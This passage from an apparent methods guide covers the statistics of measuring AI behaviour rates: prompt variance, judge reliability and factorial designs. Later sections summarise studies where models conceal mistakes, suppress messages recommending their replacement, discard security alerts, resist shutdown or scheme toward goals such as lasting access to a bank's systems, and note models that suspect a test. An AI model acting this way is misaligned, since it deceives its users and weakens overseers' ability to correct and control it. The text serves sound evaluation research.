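| 500 prompts, 1 answer each | 500 | 1.4 points |

With ten prompts, the last 450 answers reduced the error by only about one point. Spreading the 500 answers over 500 prompts would bring it down to 1.4 points. That nearly equals the naive figure of 1.3, because answers to 500 independently drawn prompts really are independent. (The small difference comes from the corrections for small samples.)

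One answer per prompt isn't always the best use of money, though, since writing and checking a new situation can cost far more than another answer. If a prompt costs as much to prepare as $c$ answers cost to sample, the formula gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget at

$$k = \sqrt{c \times \sigma_W^2/\sigma_B^2}$$

In the invented data, $\sigma_W^2$ is about three times $\sigma_B^2$. If preparing a prompt uses as much of the budget as generating 100 answers, it is best to sample about 17 answers per prompt.

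These projections depend on the estimate of $\sigma_B^2$, which is unreliable with only ten prompts. Without situation 10, the standard deviation of the observed rates would be 7.4 points instead of 15.7. The confidence interval is also unreliable. With so few prompts, the usual procedure replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26, which gives an interval from −1% to 21%, even though a rate cannot be negative. The procedure assumes that the average follows a bell curve, and ten rates with two large outliers are too few to justify that assumption.

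### Prompts that come in groups

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers in this way and describes a general remedy, the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences. A cluster is a group of scores that may be correlated, such as several questions about the same passage of text. If $d_{ci}$ is the difference between score $i$ in cluster $c$ and the overall mean, and $N$ is the number of scores, then

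$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i d_{ci}\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the differences within each cluster before squaring them. If the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the differences add up and the error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the differences mostly cancel out and the error stays close to the naive one. The formula gives an error of 4.7 points for the 500 invented answers when each prompt is a cluster, or 5.0 after the usual correction for a small number of clusters.

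Miller found that, with Anthropic models, clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, where each cluster is one school mathematics problem translated into several languages, much like a set of paraphrases.

An experimenter who writes ten paraphrases of each of the ten invented situations will have 100 prompts but still only ten situations. The standard error should then be clustered by situation. If there are $s$ situations, $w$ paraphrases of each and $k$ answers to each paraphrase, the two-level formula gains a third term:

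$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{situation}}^2}{s} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{paraphrase}}^2}{sw} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{swk}$$

The invented data have one wording per situation, so the standard deviation of 15 points combines the effects of situation and wording. Even two or three paraphrases of each situation would start to separate them.

### A fixed test and the population behind it

The standard error is 5.0 points if the ten situations are a sample from a larger population of situations. If they are the only situations of interest, perhaps because the assistant does ten standard jobs, then the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. Only the second term of the formula remains, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points, so the naive figure of 1.3 is incorrect in both cases.

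Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, which they call "benchmark accuracy", from its performance on all similar questions, which they call "generalized accuracy". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, as AI 800-3. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's online summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

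Test results often come with the narrower kind of interval. Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reanalyzes Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose leaderboard computes its intervals from reruns of the same tasks. Those intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other on the leaderboard. When the analysis also includes variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and instructions), the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs.

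For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models. A simple version for one language model is

$$\log\frac{p(x_i)}{1-p(x_i)} = \beta + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The left side is the log-odds of the behavior at prompt $i$, $\beta$ is the language model's general tendency, and $b_i$ is the deviation from that tendency at prompt $i$. Statisticians call $\beta$ a fixed effect because it is one unknown number, and $b_i$ a random effect because it is drawn from a population. A mixed model has both kinds of effect, and can also include named features of the situation as fixed effects.

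Log-odds can take any value, so an interval computed on that scale never converts to a rate below 0% or above 100%. Keller and colleagues also obtained narrower intervals with mixed models than with simple averages. Mixed models require an extra assumption, usually that the $b_i$ follow a bell curve. A language model that behaves well on nearly every prompt but badly on a small cluster of them would violate this assumption. The experimenter can use the fitted model to check for this, but ten prompts would rarely be enough to tell.

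Fitting such a model also separates the two kinds of variance. The NIST summary compares two tasks from BIG-bench Hard on which the tested models averaged about 83%. One consists of questions about small tables of data, and the other of questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the table task were more consistent for any one question but differed more from question to question than on the logic task, which the averages alone don't show.

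### When to sample the same prompt again

Estimating the rate at a single prompt requires repeated answers to that prompt. The standard error of $\hat p(x)$ is $\sqrt{p(x)(1-p(x))/k}$, and sampling other prompts does not reduce it. In situation 10 of the invented data, where the assistant concealed its mistake in half of the answers, the standard error with 50 answers is about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 100 answers, and reducing it to 2 would take 625. An experimenter needs this precision to compare two wordings of one request or to find out whether a bad answer will recur.

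To separate $\sigma_B^2$ from $\sigma_W^2$, the experimenter also needs a second answer to at least some prompts. Two answers each are enough in principle, because the chance that both answers to a randomly drawn prompt show the behavior is the mean of $p(x)^2$, which equals $\mu^2 + \sigma_B^2$. This chance is 3.3% with the components estimated from the invented data, but would be 1% if every prompt had the same 10% rate.

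A model may refuse a harmful request in one sample and help with it in another. Larsen collected 20 answers to each harmful request from every model, and the judge's verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. On average, only 57% of the verdicts on requests for copyrighted text matched the most common verdict for that request, compared with 99% for requests about self-harm. Some of the changes were between refusal and partial help, and when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with a changed verdict fell from 25% to 11%.

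These shares are hard to compare with other studies because they grow with the number of answers. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, the chance of seeing both compliance and refusal is 23% in five answers and 64% in twenty. The between-prompt and within-prompt variances do not grow with the number of answers. Larsen's twenty answers also span four temperatures, so they are not repeated draws from one distribution.

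For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single answer matched the majority verdict across five seeds 90.3% of the time. The true agreement is probably lower, because the single answer was one of the five. Larsen concludes that testing each request once is unreliable. That is right for verdicts on individual requests, but sampling randomness matters much less for the average compliance rate. If a model complies with 6% of 876 independent requests, one answer to each gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

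Sampling each prompt repeatedly also helps when comparing two models on the same prompts. If the same prompts raise the rate of the behavior in both models, that shared variation cancels when the experimenter subtracts one model's rate from the other's at each prompt. This leaves the variation across prompts in the difference between the models, plus the sampling noise of both, and the noise can be the larger part. In a worked example by Miller with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

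Wang found that in paired comparisons across many benchmarks, sampling noise usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference needed for statistical significance was about 11 points with an unpaired comparison and one answer per problem. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers reduced it to 2 to 4 points.

Those benchmarks measure ability, and similar models tend to fail on the same hard questions. Two models may not misbehave on the same prompts, especially if they had different safety training. An experimenter can check by correlating the models' rates of misbehavior across prompts in a small pilot study. If the correlation is weak, pairing adds little precision, and new prompts are again the better choice.

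### Why temperature zero does not help

Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeated sampling, because it mostly converts within-prompt variance into between-prompt variance. Miller, who advises testers not to "touch the thermostat", gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of these chances is 1/12. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, so the variance triples to 1/4. Sampling one answer to each question at the original temperature would give the same total variance, and averaging repeated answers could reduce it. Repeats don't help at temperature 0, because the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

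Temperature 0 can also change the average. If the chances are spread evenly between one third and 1, their mean is 67%, but the score at temperature 0 is 75%. Zhang and colleagues found shifts in both directions on real benchmarks. On MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and 29.0% with sampling. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it scored 74.5% and 71.1%.

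Measuring a disposition at temperature 0 can do worse than shift the result by a few points. Suppose that in each of the ten invented situations, the choice to conceal the mistake depends on a single token. At temperature 0, the assistant would always disclose the mistake in situations 1 to 9, because concealment is the less likely choice in each. The measurement would therefore miss the concealment in situation 9, which users would see about one time in four. In situation 10 the two tokens are almost tied, so a tiny difference in probability would determine whether the assistant always or never conceals the mistake. The measured average across the ten situations would be either 10% or 0%.

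The effect is harder to predict when a model reasons at length before answering. Messing notes that greedy decoding can lock in early word choices that do not reflect the wider distribution of answers.

The Thinking Machines experiment showed that output can vary even at temperature 0. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text across five seeds for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 18%. A seed controls only the random choice of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that making the arithmetic reproducible is a separate problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that token probabilities generally varied more when four chips shared the work than when two did. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed most of the problem.

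Larsen suggests that one answer per request is enough at temperature 0, because a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of five seeds 98.7% of the time. This shows that the verdict is reproducible at that temperature. If the product runs at temperature 1, however, the verdict comes from a setting that its users don't get.

Testers should therefore sample at the settings the deployed system will use, and use temperature 0 only if the product does. When the behavior is a single token, such as a choice between options A and B, and the developer makes token probabilities available, Miller recommends using the probability itself, which gives $p(x)$ directly, without sampling noise.

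### Models, prompts and repeats in one design

In addition to prompts and random samples, an experiment may vary the tested model, the judge and the judge's instructions. A crossed design tests every combination of these, so that, for example, every judge scores every answer. The experimenter can then estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, and how much comes from interactions, such as one judge being unusually strict about one kind of answer.

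The method for doing this is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests. A generalizability study first uses crossed data to estimate the variance due to each source of variation, called a facet, and to each interaction between facets. A decision study then uses these estimates to predict the precision of other designs, as the table for the invented data did with prompts and answers.

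*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) is a conventional example. It uses scores from two human raters and seven AI raters on writing by 30 test-takers, with two tasks of each of two types. The study treats tasks and raters as samples from larger populations in order to generalize beyond them. An experimenter who would use only one particular judge could instead treat that judge as fixed, and the choice of judge would then add no uncertainty to the result.

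The share of variation that comes from each source depends on what the experimenter measures, even within one set of answers. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They sampled 100 answers from each model to each of ten prompts, then scored the answers for originality and counted the ideas.

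| Source | Share of variance in originality | Share of variance in number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the rest comes from models responding differently to the same prompt. The ten prompts ranged from ones with typing errors to ones with instructions to adopt a creative persona, so the 36.4% combines the effects of wording with those of real changes in context. Repeated sampling accounts for about three times as large a share of the variance in the number of ideas as in originality, so the number of repeats that suits one behavior may not suit another.

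### Total evaluation error

Messing adapts generalizability theory to language models under the name "total evaluation error". The framework describes a single score $Y$ as a sum:

$$Y = \mu + \underbrace{\alpha+\phi+\tau+\lambda}_{\text{separate effects}} + \underbrace{\alpha\lambda+\phi\lambda+\alpha\phi+\alpha\tau+\phi\tau}_{\text{interactions}} + \epsilon + \rho$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $\alpha$, $\phi$, $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are the separate effects of the item, wording, temperature and model. Each pair of letters is a single term for the interaction between two factors, not a product. For instance, $\alpha\lambda$ is large when a model responds unusually to a particular item. The term $\epsilon$ contains more complicated interactions, and $\rho$ is the variation between repeated calls. Depending on the application, the "model" is either the tested model or the judge.

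For a design with $N$ items, $V$ wordings, $M$ models and $R$ repeats at a given temperature, the planning formula for the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_{\alpha\tau}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_\phi^2+\sigma_{\phi\tau}^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_\lambda^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\alpha\phi}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_{\alpha\lambda}^2}{NM} + \frac{\sigma_{\phi\lambda}^2}{VM} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{NVM} + \frac{\sigma_\rho^2}{NVMR}$$

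Each component is divided by the number of separate draws of it that the design averages over. Adding items doesn't shrink the terms without $N$, so an experimenter with one judge and one wording can collect thousands of items and still have a large error. Messing demonstrated this with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers, using the average result over three judges and five wordings as the benchmark for accuracy. With 100 matches, nominal 95% intervals from a single judge and wording contained that average reasonably often. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

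Messing's safety example uses AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether models give unsafe answers in areas such as hate speech and violent crime. Four models each received 36 prompts, and removing three refusals left 141 answers. Three judges scored each answer under five wordings of the judge's instructions, with eight repeats. The percentages below are shares of the variance of the average safety score.

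| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Interaction of item and judge | 16.7% |
| Interaction of wording and judge | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |
| Repeated calls | under 0.5% |

The figure for wording reflects changes in the judge's wording, which the tested models never saw. Each item in this analysis is a fixed pair of a prompt and a model's answer to it. The result therefore does not imply that rewording a request has little effect on whether a model answers safely, and it does not measure the tested models' sampling randomness.

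The 0.5% for the judge's instructions means that no wording made all three judges noticeably stricter or more lenient. But wordings affected the judges differently, as the 12.4% interaction shows, so the wording still matters to a tester who relies on one judge.

Judges accounted for so much of the variance partly because 94% of the answers were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed about the remaining borderline ones. The exact share is uncertain because there were only three judges, but the judge-related terms together made up 68% to 83% of the variance whichever judge Messing left out. MLCommons, which publishes the benchmark, paid Messing's salary for this work, but it does not obviously benefit from a finding that the benchmark's scores depend on the choice of judge.

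The decision study projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Averaging over judges makes a result less dependent on any one of them, but it cannot correct an error they all share. The experimenter needs human-labeled answers to correct that kind of error.

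In another application, Messing varied the wording that the tested models themselves received on MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key and no judge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and all the terms for wording together made up 2.7%. Messing excluded a fifth wording because it did not ask the models to answer with a letter, so many of their answers were cut off. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%. A small effect of wording on knowledge questions does not show that its effect on deception would also be small.

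### Judges that favor particular models

Messing's framework does not yet include a term for a judge that favors one tested model over another. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this interaction for general answer quality, using 42 combinations of model and prompt configuration. Nine judges scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand's measure of reliability is the share of variance in the average scores that reflects real differences between the tested systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, it approaches

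$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance of the interaction between system and judge. The expression does not depend on the number of questions, so adding questions cannot raise reliability above this ceiling.

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, the ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges, below the conventional target of 0.80. The panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling was almost exactly 0.80, and it was higher on the other three sets of questions. So the size of the problem depends on which judges a tester would seriously consider.

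Giving the judges better instructions helped more than adding judges. When Anand first used a general scoring guide, MT-Bench needed 18 judges to reach 0.80. It needed three with the benchmark's own guide, a 10-point scale and reference answers. For a disposition such as concealment, the equivalent would be a precise definition with examples of borderline cases.

Asking the judge which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. Such comparisons are useful for ranking models but less useful for measuring a propensity, because knowing that one answer is more deceptive than another does not establish how often either model deceives.

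Running the same judge repeatedly is a poor test of its reliability. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave each one the same score both times. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, but a consistently bad judge would have received the same coefficient. Rewording the judge's instructions is more informative, though the study's simulations suggest that three phrasings give only a rough estimate.

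Identical scores can also result from caching. When Anand first asked the judges to repeat their scoring, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, because the service that relayed the requests had stored the earlier responses and returned them again. A tested model's answers could be cached in the same way, and fifty copies of one answer would look like a behavior that occurs 0% or 100% of the time, with no within-prompt variance. Anand detected the problem by recording each response's identifier, which any experimenter who samples a prompt repeatedly should also do.

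## Testing which features of a situation change behavior

In the invented data, the assistant concealed its mistake in 2% of answers in situation 3 and in 50% in situation 10. Nearly all of that gap comes from the prompts, but the variance components don't show which features of the prompts cause it. The situations could differ in how much damage the mistake did, who the user is, whether anyone will check the work, and many smaller details. The experimenter has to vary these features separately to find out which ones change the rate.

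### How a factorial experiment works

A factorial experiment varies several features of a situation at once. The experimenter turns each feature, called a factor, on or off or sets it to one of several values. To do this, the experimenter lists the features that might affect the behavior and writes the situation as a template with a slot for each. One slot might hold a sentence saying that a supervisor will read the answer, and another might hold an email about plans to replace the assistant. Software fills each slot at random, independently of the others, and runs the model on the resulting prompt. After many runs, a regression estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate of the behavior.

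Because the software fills the slots independently, the answers with a supervisor and those without one have about the same mix of other factors, so the supervisor is the likely cause of any clear difference in how often the behavior occurs. Each answer also helps to estimate the effect of every factor. With ten two-valued factors and 1,000 answers, each factor is on in about 500 answers and off in about 500. Changing one factor at a time from a common starting point would split the 1,000 answers among eleven prompts, with about 91 for each.

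Researchers who draw combinations at random also don't have to run all of them. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors with two to eight values each, which allows about 7.4 million combinations, but they collected fewer than 630,000 answers across all their models and situations. They say the main obstacle to building more situations was writing ones in which every combination made sense.

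### Odds ratios

The regression is a logistic one, which works with the odds of the behavior:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + c_2(F_2) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

Here $p$ is the rate of the behavior, $b$ is the starting level for one model in one environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the amount that the current value of factor $i$ adds. The left side is the same log-odds as in the previous section's mixed models. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so each factor's effect is an odds ratio, which is the odds with the factor present divided by the odds with it absent.

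| Change in rate | Difference in points | Odds before and after | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 0.010 and 0.020 | 2.0 |
| 33% to 50% | 17 | 0.49 and 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 24 and 49 | 2.0 |
| 1% to 5% | 4 | 0.010 and 0.053 | 5.2 |
| 50% to 54% | 4 | 1.00 and 1.17 | 1.2 |

The last two rows show why Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points. Both changes are four points, but the first makes a rare behavior five times as common, while the second is small relative to the starting rate. However, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates only when the behavior is rare. AISI's summary of the study describes an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the rate. That is about right if the rate starts at 1%, but a rate of 50% would rise only to 60%.

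Suppose a threat to replace the assistant doubles the odds of concealment in the invented data. The concealment rate would rise from 2% to 3.9% in situation 3, from 24% to 38.7% in situation 9 and from 50% to 66.7% in situation 10. The average over all ten situations would rise from 10% to 15.5%. An experimenter who computed the odds ratio from those two averages would get 1.65, although the true ratio is 2 in every situation where concealment occurs. Giving each situation its own starting level $b$ avoids this error, so Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a separate $b$ for each pair of model and environment.

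They fitted the regression with a toolkit that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues describe in *HiBayES* (2025). It uses Bayesian methods: the analyst first states how plausible each possible effect is (the prior), and the software then updates this with the data to give a range of plausible values for every effect. The toolkit is designed for data with several levels, such as repeated answers to questions from different subject areas. If one area has few answers, the software pulls its estimate partway toward those of the other areas, which Luettgau and colleagues say keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points. They also point out that a Bayesian analysis can support the conclusion that two conditions are equivalent, whereas a t-test that finds no significant difference is inconclusive.

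The analyst has to choose the prior and check that the fitting procedure has converged, and when there is little data, the prior largely determines the result. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded six of their 23 models from one comparison for this reason.

### What the AISI experiment measured

Järviniemi and colleagues studied "unsanctioned behavior", in which a model acts on its own in ways that violate norms or human intentions. They avoided the word "misaligned" because it implies that the model behaves this way because its values differ from humans', and their observations often allowed other explanations. Each environment had its own definition of unsanctioned behavior, which GPT-5 used to judge the answers.

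The 11 environments are variations on six scenarios. In one, an assistant ranks Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI. In a third, a user asks an email assistant to send a message arguing against buying computer chips, and the assistant can fail to send it.

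Six of the factors are "strategic", meaning they affect how useful or risky misbehavior would be to an agent pursuing a goal. The idea comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.

| Factor | What changes | Group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal | Strategic | Among the four largest |
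| Goal conflict | Whether the humans' aims clash with the AI's | Strategic | Among the four largest |
| Threat | Whether the AI faces replacement, another threat or none | Strategic | Less consistent |
| Reasoning privacy | Who can supposedly read the AI's reasoning | Strategic | Less consistent |
| Action oversight | Whether a person will review the AI's actions | Strategic | Weak and inconsistent |
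| Action efficacy | Whether the behavior would achieve its purpose | Strategic | Small |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Whether the prompt forbids acts that humans would reject | Non-strategic | Among the four largest |
| Independence instruction | Whether the AI should act alone or consult humans | Non-strategic | Among the four largest |
| Reasoning instruction | How the AI should think about the task | Non-strategic | Smaller |
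| Filler | How much irrelevant material the prompt contains | Non-strategic | Differs between developers |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | Non-strategic | No consistent pattern |
| Reasoning tag | The label around the AI's written reasoning | Non-strategic | Very small |

The 23 models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the most capable included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave 628,653 answers, of which the judge classed 132,669 (21%) as unsanctioned. The experimenters sampled most heavily where they expected to learn the most, so the 21% does not estimate how often the models would behave this way under any natural distribution of prompts. More than a quarter of the 253 pairs of model and environment showed no unsanctioned behavior. GPT-5 showed none in ten of the eleven environments, but in the other it failed to flag a wrong automated decision in 30% of its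 answers. Some failures of that kind may come from confusion about the task, which would make them failures of ability.

### What changed the rate

Giving a model a goal, or making its goal conflict with the humans' goals, multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behavior by roughly 1.5, depending on the group of models. When either change clearly affected a single model in a single environment, it did so in the expected direction 92% of the time. Instructions to avoid misaligned acts or to consult humans had comparably large effects.

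To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted the regression with only the strategic factors, only the non-strategic ones, both, and neither. If $L$ is each regression's log-likelihood, a measure of how well it predicts the answers, the share of the explained variation that belongs to the strategic factors is

$$\text{share} = \frac{(L_{\text{strategic}} - L_{\text{neither}}) + (L_{\text{both}} - L_{\text{non-strategic}})}{2\,(L_{\text{both}} - L_{\text{neither}})}$$

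This averages the improvement from adding the strategic factors first and from adding them last. The share was slightly over half across the 17 models with enough data, and between 30% and 70% for most of them.

In its summary, AISI writes that strategic factors explain roughly half of "all changes in behaviour". This is too strong, because the formula divides up only the variation that the regression explains. For a few pairs of model and environment, the experimenters collected 30 answers to each of a random set of prompts, to estimate how well any function of the factors could predict the behavior. The regression on the 12 factors often fell well short of this limit. Even with extra features specific to each environment, it reached only about half the limit on average. AISI acknowledges that the share credited to strategic factors also depends on which factors the experimenters chose.

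Those extra features help show whether wording and context affect behavior differently. Rewording the user's instructions had practically no effect, but changing the stated threshold for reporting an incident, or making an alert look theatrical, had a large effect.

The share of strategic factors showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues found some evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict, but it is weak. Much of it comes from the chip-purchase environment, where the Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. Asking first counted as unsanctioned, although a careful human assistant might do the same. After the experimenters removed the four most ambiguous environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank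 greatly in the more capable half of the models, and the strategic share for those models fell too.

Whether misbehavior would achieve its aim made little difference to the models' behavior. In one version of the email scenario, the user's calendar shows a meeting with the recipient later that day, so withholding the email would not keep the information from getting through. An agent that misbehaves to bring about a result should be less likely to do so when the action would fail. Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effect as some evidence that models respond more to what stands out in the story than to consequences. But they don't know whether the models understood that the action would fail, and these cues were subtler than the threats and conflicts, which often ran to several paragraphs.

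The results are less certain than the number of answers makes them look, because the pooled regression assumes that a factor has the same effect in every environment and for every model in the group. Thousands more answers from the same six scenarios would do little to show how large the effect is in a seventh. The experimenters considered a regression that let effects vary between environments, but concluded that it would need many more environments than they had.

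### Why measure changes instead of rates

To defend their focus on changes in behavior, Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that resists shutdown. Rerunning the scenario without the threat to the model helps to show whether self-preservation is the cause.

Their second example is a model that rarely interferes with shutdown. A developer might conclude that a new training method has reduced self-preservation, but the method may only have taught the model to leave alone any process that humans have set up. The two explanations predict different behavior when the model faces a threat, such as a memo recommending a competitor's product, that looks nothing like a shutdown procedure. The experimenter can tell them apart by comparing how often the model tries to interfere when interference could change the outcome and when it could not. A self-preserving model should interfere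 more in the first case.

This comparison is more informative than a single rate, but varying one factor rarely shows why the behavior changed. Adding a threat also makes the scenario more dramatic, and a model may respond to the drama. The experimenter therefore needs other changes that add only one of the two. An odds ratio also doesn't measure how common the behavior is.

### Circular analysis

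A comparison between conditions can also mislead if the experimenter chose the scenario because it produced the behavior. Suppose an experimenter studying concealment in the invented data picks situation 10 because its 50% rate is the highest, then removes one feature, such as the threat to replace the assistant, and the rate falls. Part of the 50% may have been sampling luck, which fresh answers to the same prompt would reveal. The rest is real, but it may depend on an accidental combination of details that almost any edit would disturb. If the edited prompt were a new draw from the same population, its expected rate would be about 10% whatever the experimenter had removed. This drop, known as regression to the mean, would look like a large effect of the threat.

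Järviniemi and colleagues call the mistake circular analysis. They risked making it themselves because they had tuned their scenarios to produce unsanctioned behavior, sometimes by trying around a dozen modifications or rewriting large parts of an environment. To reduce this risk, they tested each modification on randomly drawn combinations of factors and kept those that raised the average rate of unsanctioned behavior across the combinations. They also drew the test models at random to avoid tuning the scenarios to one model's weaknesses.

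These precautions would remove most of the bias if every value of a factor were equally likely, but the experimenters favored values they expected to produce misbehavior. Goal conflict was present in 75% of draws and a goal instruction in 89%, while each of the three instructions against misbehavior had only a 5% probability. As a result, the tuning relied mainly on prompts that had goals and conflicts but lacked those instructions. The experimenters acknowledge that this could make the rarer conditions look safer than they are, but they doubt that the bias is large. Any such bias would exaggerate most of the study's strongest effects. It would also exaggerate the effect of action efficacy, since the behavior would have worked in 85% of draws, so the finding that this effect is small is harder to dismiss.

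Such precautions don't make the scenarios typical of real use, and some models, mostly in the Claude 4.5 family, wrote that they might be in a test. A stronger design would tune the scenarios on one set of factors and environments and measure the effects on another set not used for tuning. It would also include edits that shouldn't matter, about as large as the real ones, and measure how far the rate falls after them.

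### System prompts and goals in agents

Several 2026 experiments use factorial methods to study scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues separated features of the agent (the model, system prompt and tools) from features of its environment (the stakes, the oversight and how much the agent can affect the outcome). They varied these features in four realistic settings where agents could preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals.

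Elstner reports that the baseline rate was near zero, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which reached 3% in one setting. The rate could rise to high levels when the researchers added passages to the system prompt that they had written to encourage agency and the pursuit of goals. Adding passages from the system prompts of real agent products rarely had this effect. The system prompt can therefore have a very large effect without this being a common problem in current products, and an odds ratio alone would not show the difference.

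Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *SchemeArena*. They tested five models on 400 scenarios in which an agent with access to files and tools has an ordinary task. With no added goal, pressure or hints, the rate of scheming was 22% to 32%, depending on the model. Pressure, such as a warning that the agent would lose its contract if it failed, added 2 to 8.5 points. A long-term goal in the system prompt raised the rate to 74% to 81% for the four models with reported figures, which implies an odds ratio of at least 6.

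This is much larger than the 1.5 in *Propensity Inference*, probably in part because the goals were different. Järviniemi and colleagues gave models goals such as achieving business results. In an example from *SchemeArena*, the system prompt instructs the agent to gain lasting access to a bank's systems and create dependencies that keep it in use. An agent that pursues this misaligned goal is following its instructions.

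The scenarios also illustrate circular analysis. Ruan and colleagues first ran each candidate scenario with a long-term goal and a hint about how to pursue it, and kept it only if at least one of four models schemed. Because of this selection, we should expect the scheming rate to fall somewhat when the goal is removed. The effect was just as large for Qwen3-8B and o1, which weren't used in the selection, so chance results from the four selection models can't explain it. It could still depend on having selected scenarios where a goal happens to lead to scheming.

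The judge may also be unreliable. In a comparison with human annotators, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and it missed no scheming. Those three figures can occur together only if the judge flagged every transcript in the comparison, including the 17% that people considered clean. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that the judge can recognize an honest agent, and some of the 22% to 32% may be false alarms.

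Oversight had no reliable deterrent effect in either study. In *SchemeArena*, telling three of the models that someone was monitoring their actions but not their thoughts raised each model's rate by about five points. If the conditions are treated as independent samples, with about 400 answers in each, no single increase is clearly beyond chance, though all three rates rose. The models might have been responding to the news that their thoughts were not monitored.

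Testing models in more realistic situations would help show which of these effects also occur in actual work. *AutoHoney* (2026) describes software that places opportunities to scheme in real production codebases and automatically varies the features of those opportunities.

### How far this answers the critics of scheming research

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were impressed when Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the evidence for scheming suffers from similar faults,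 though they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

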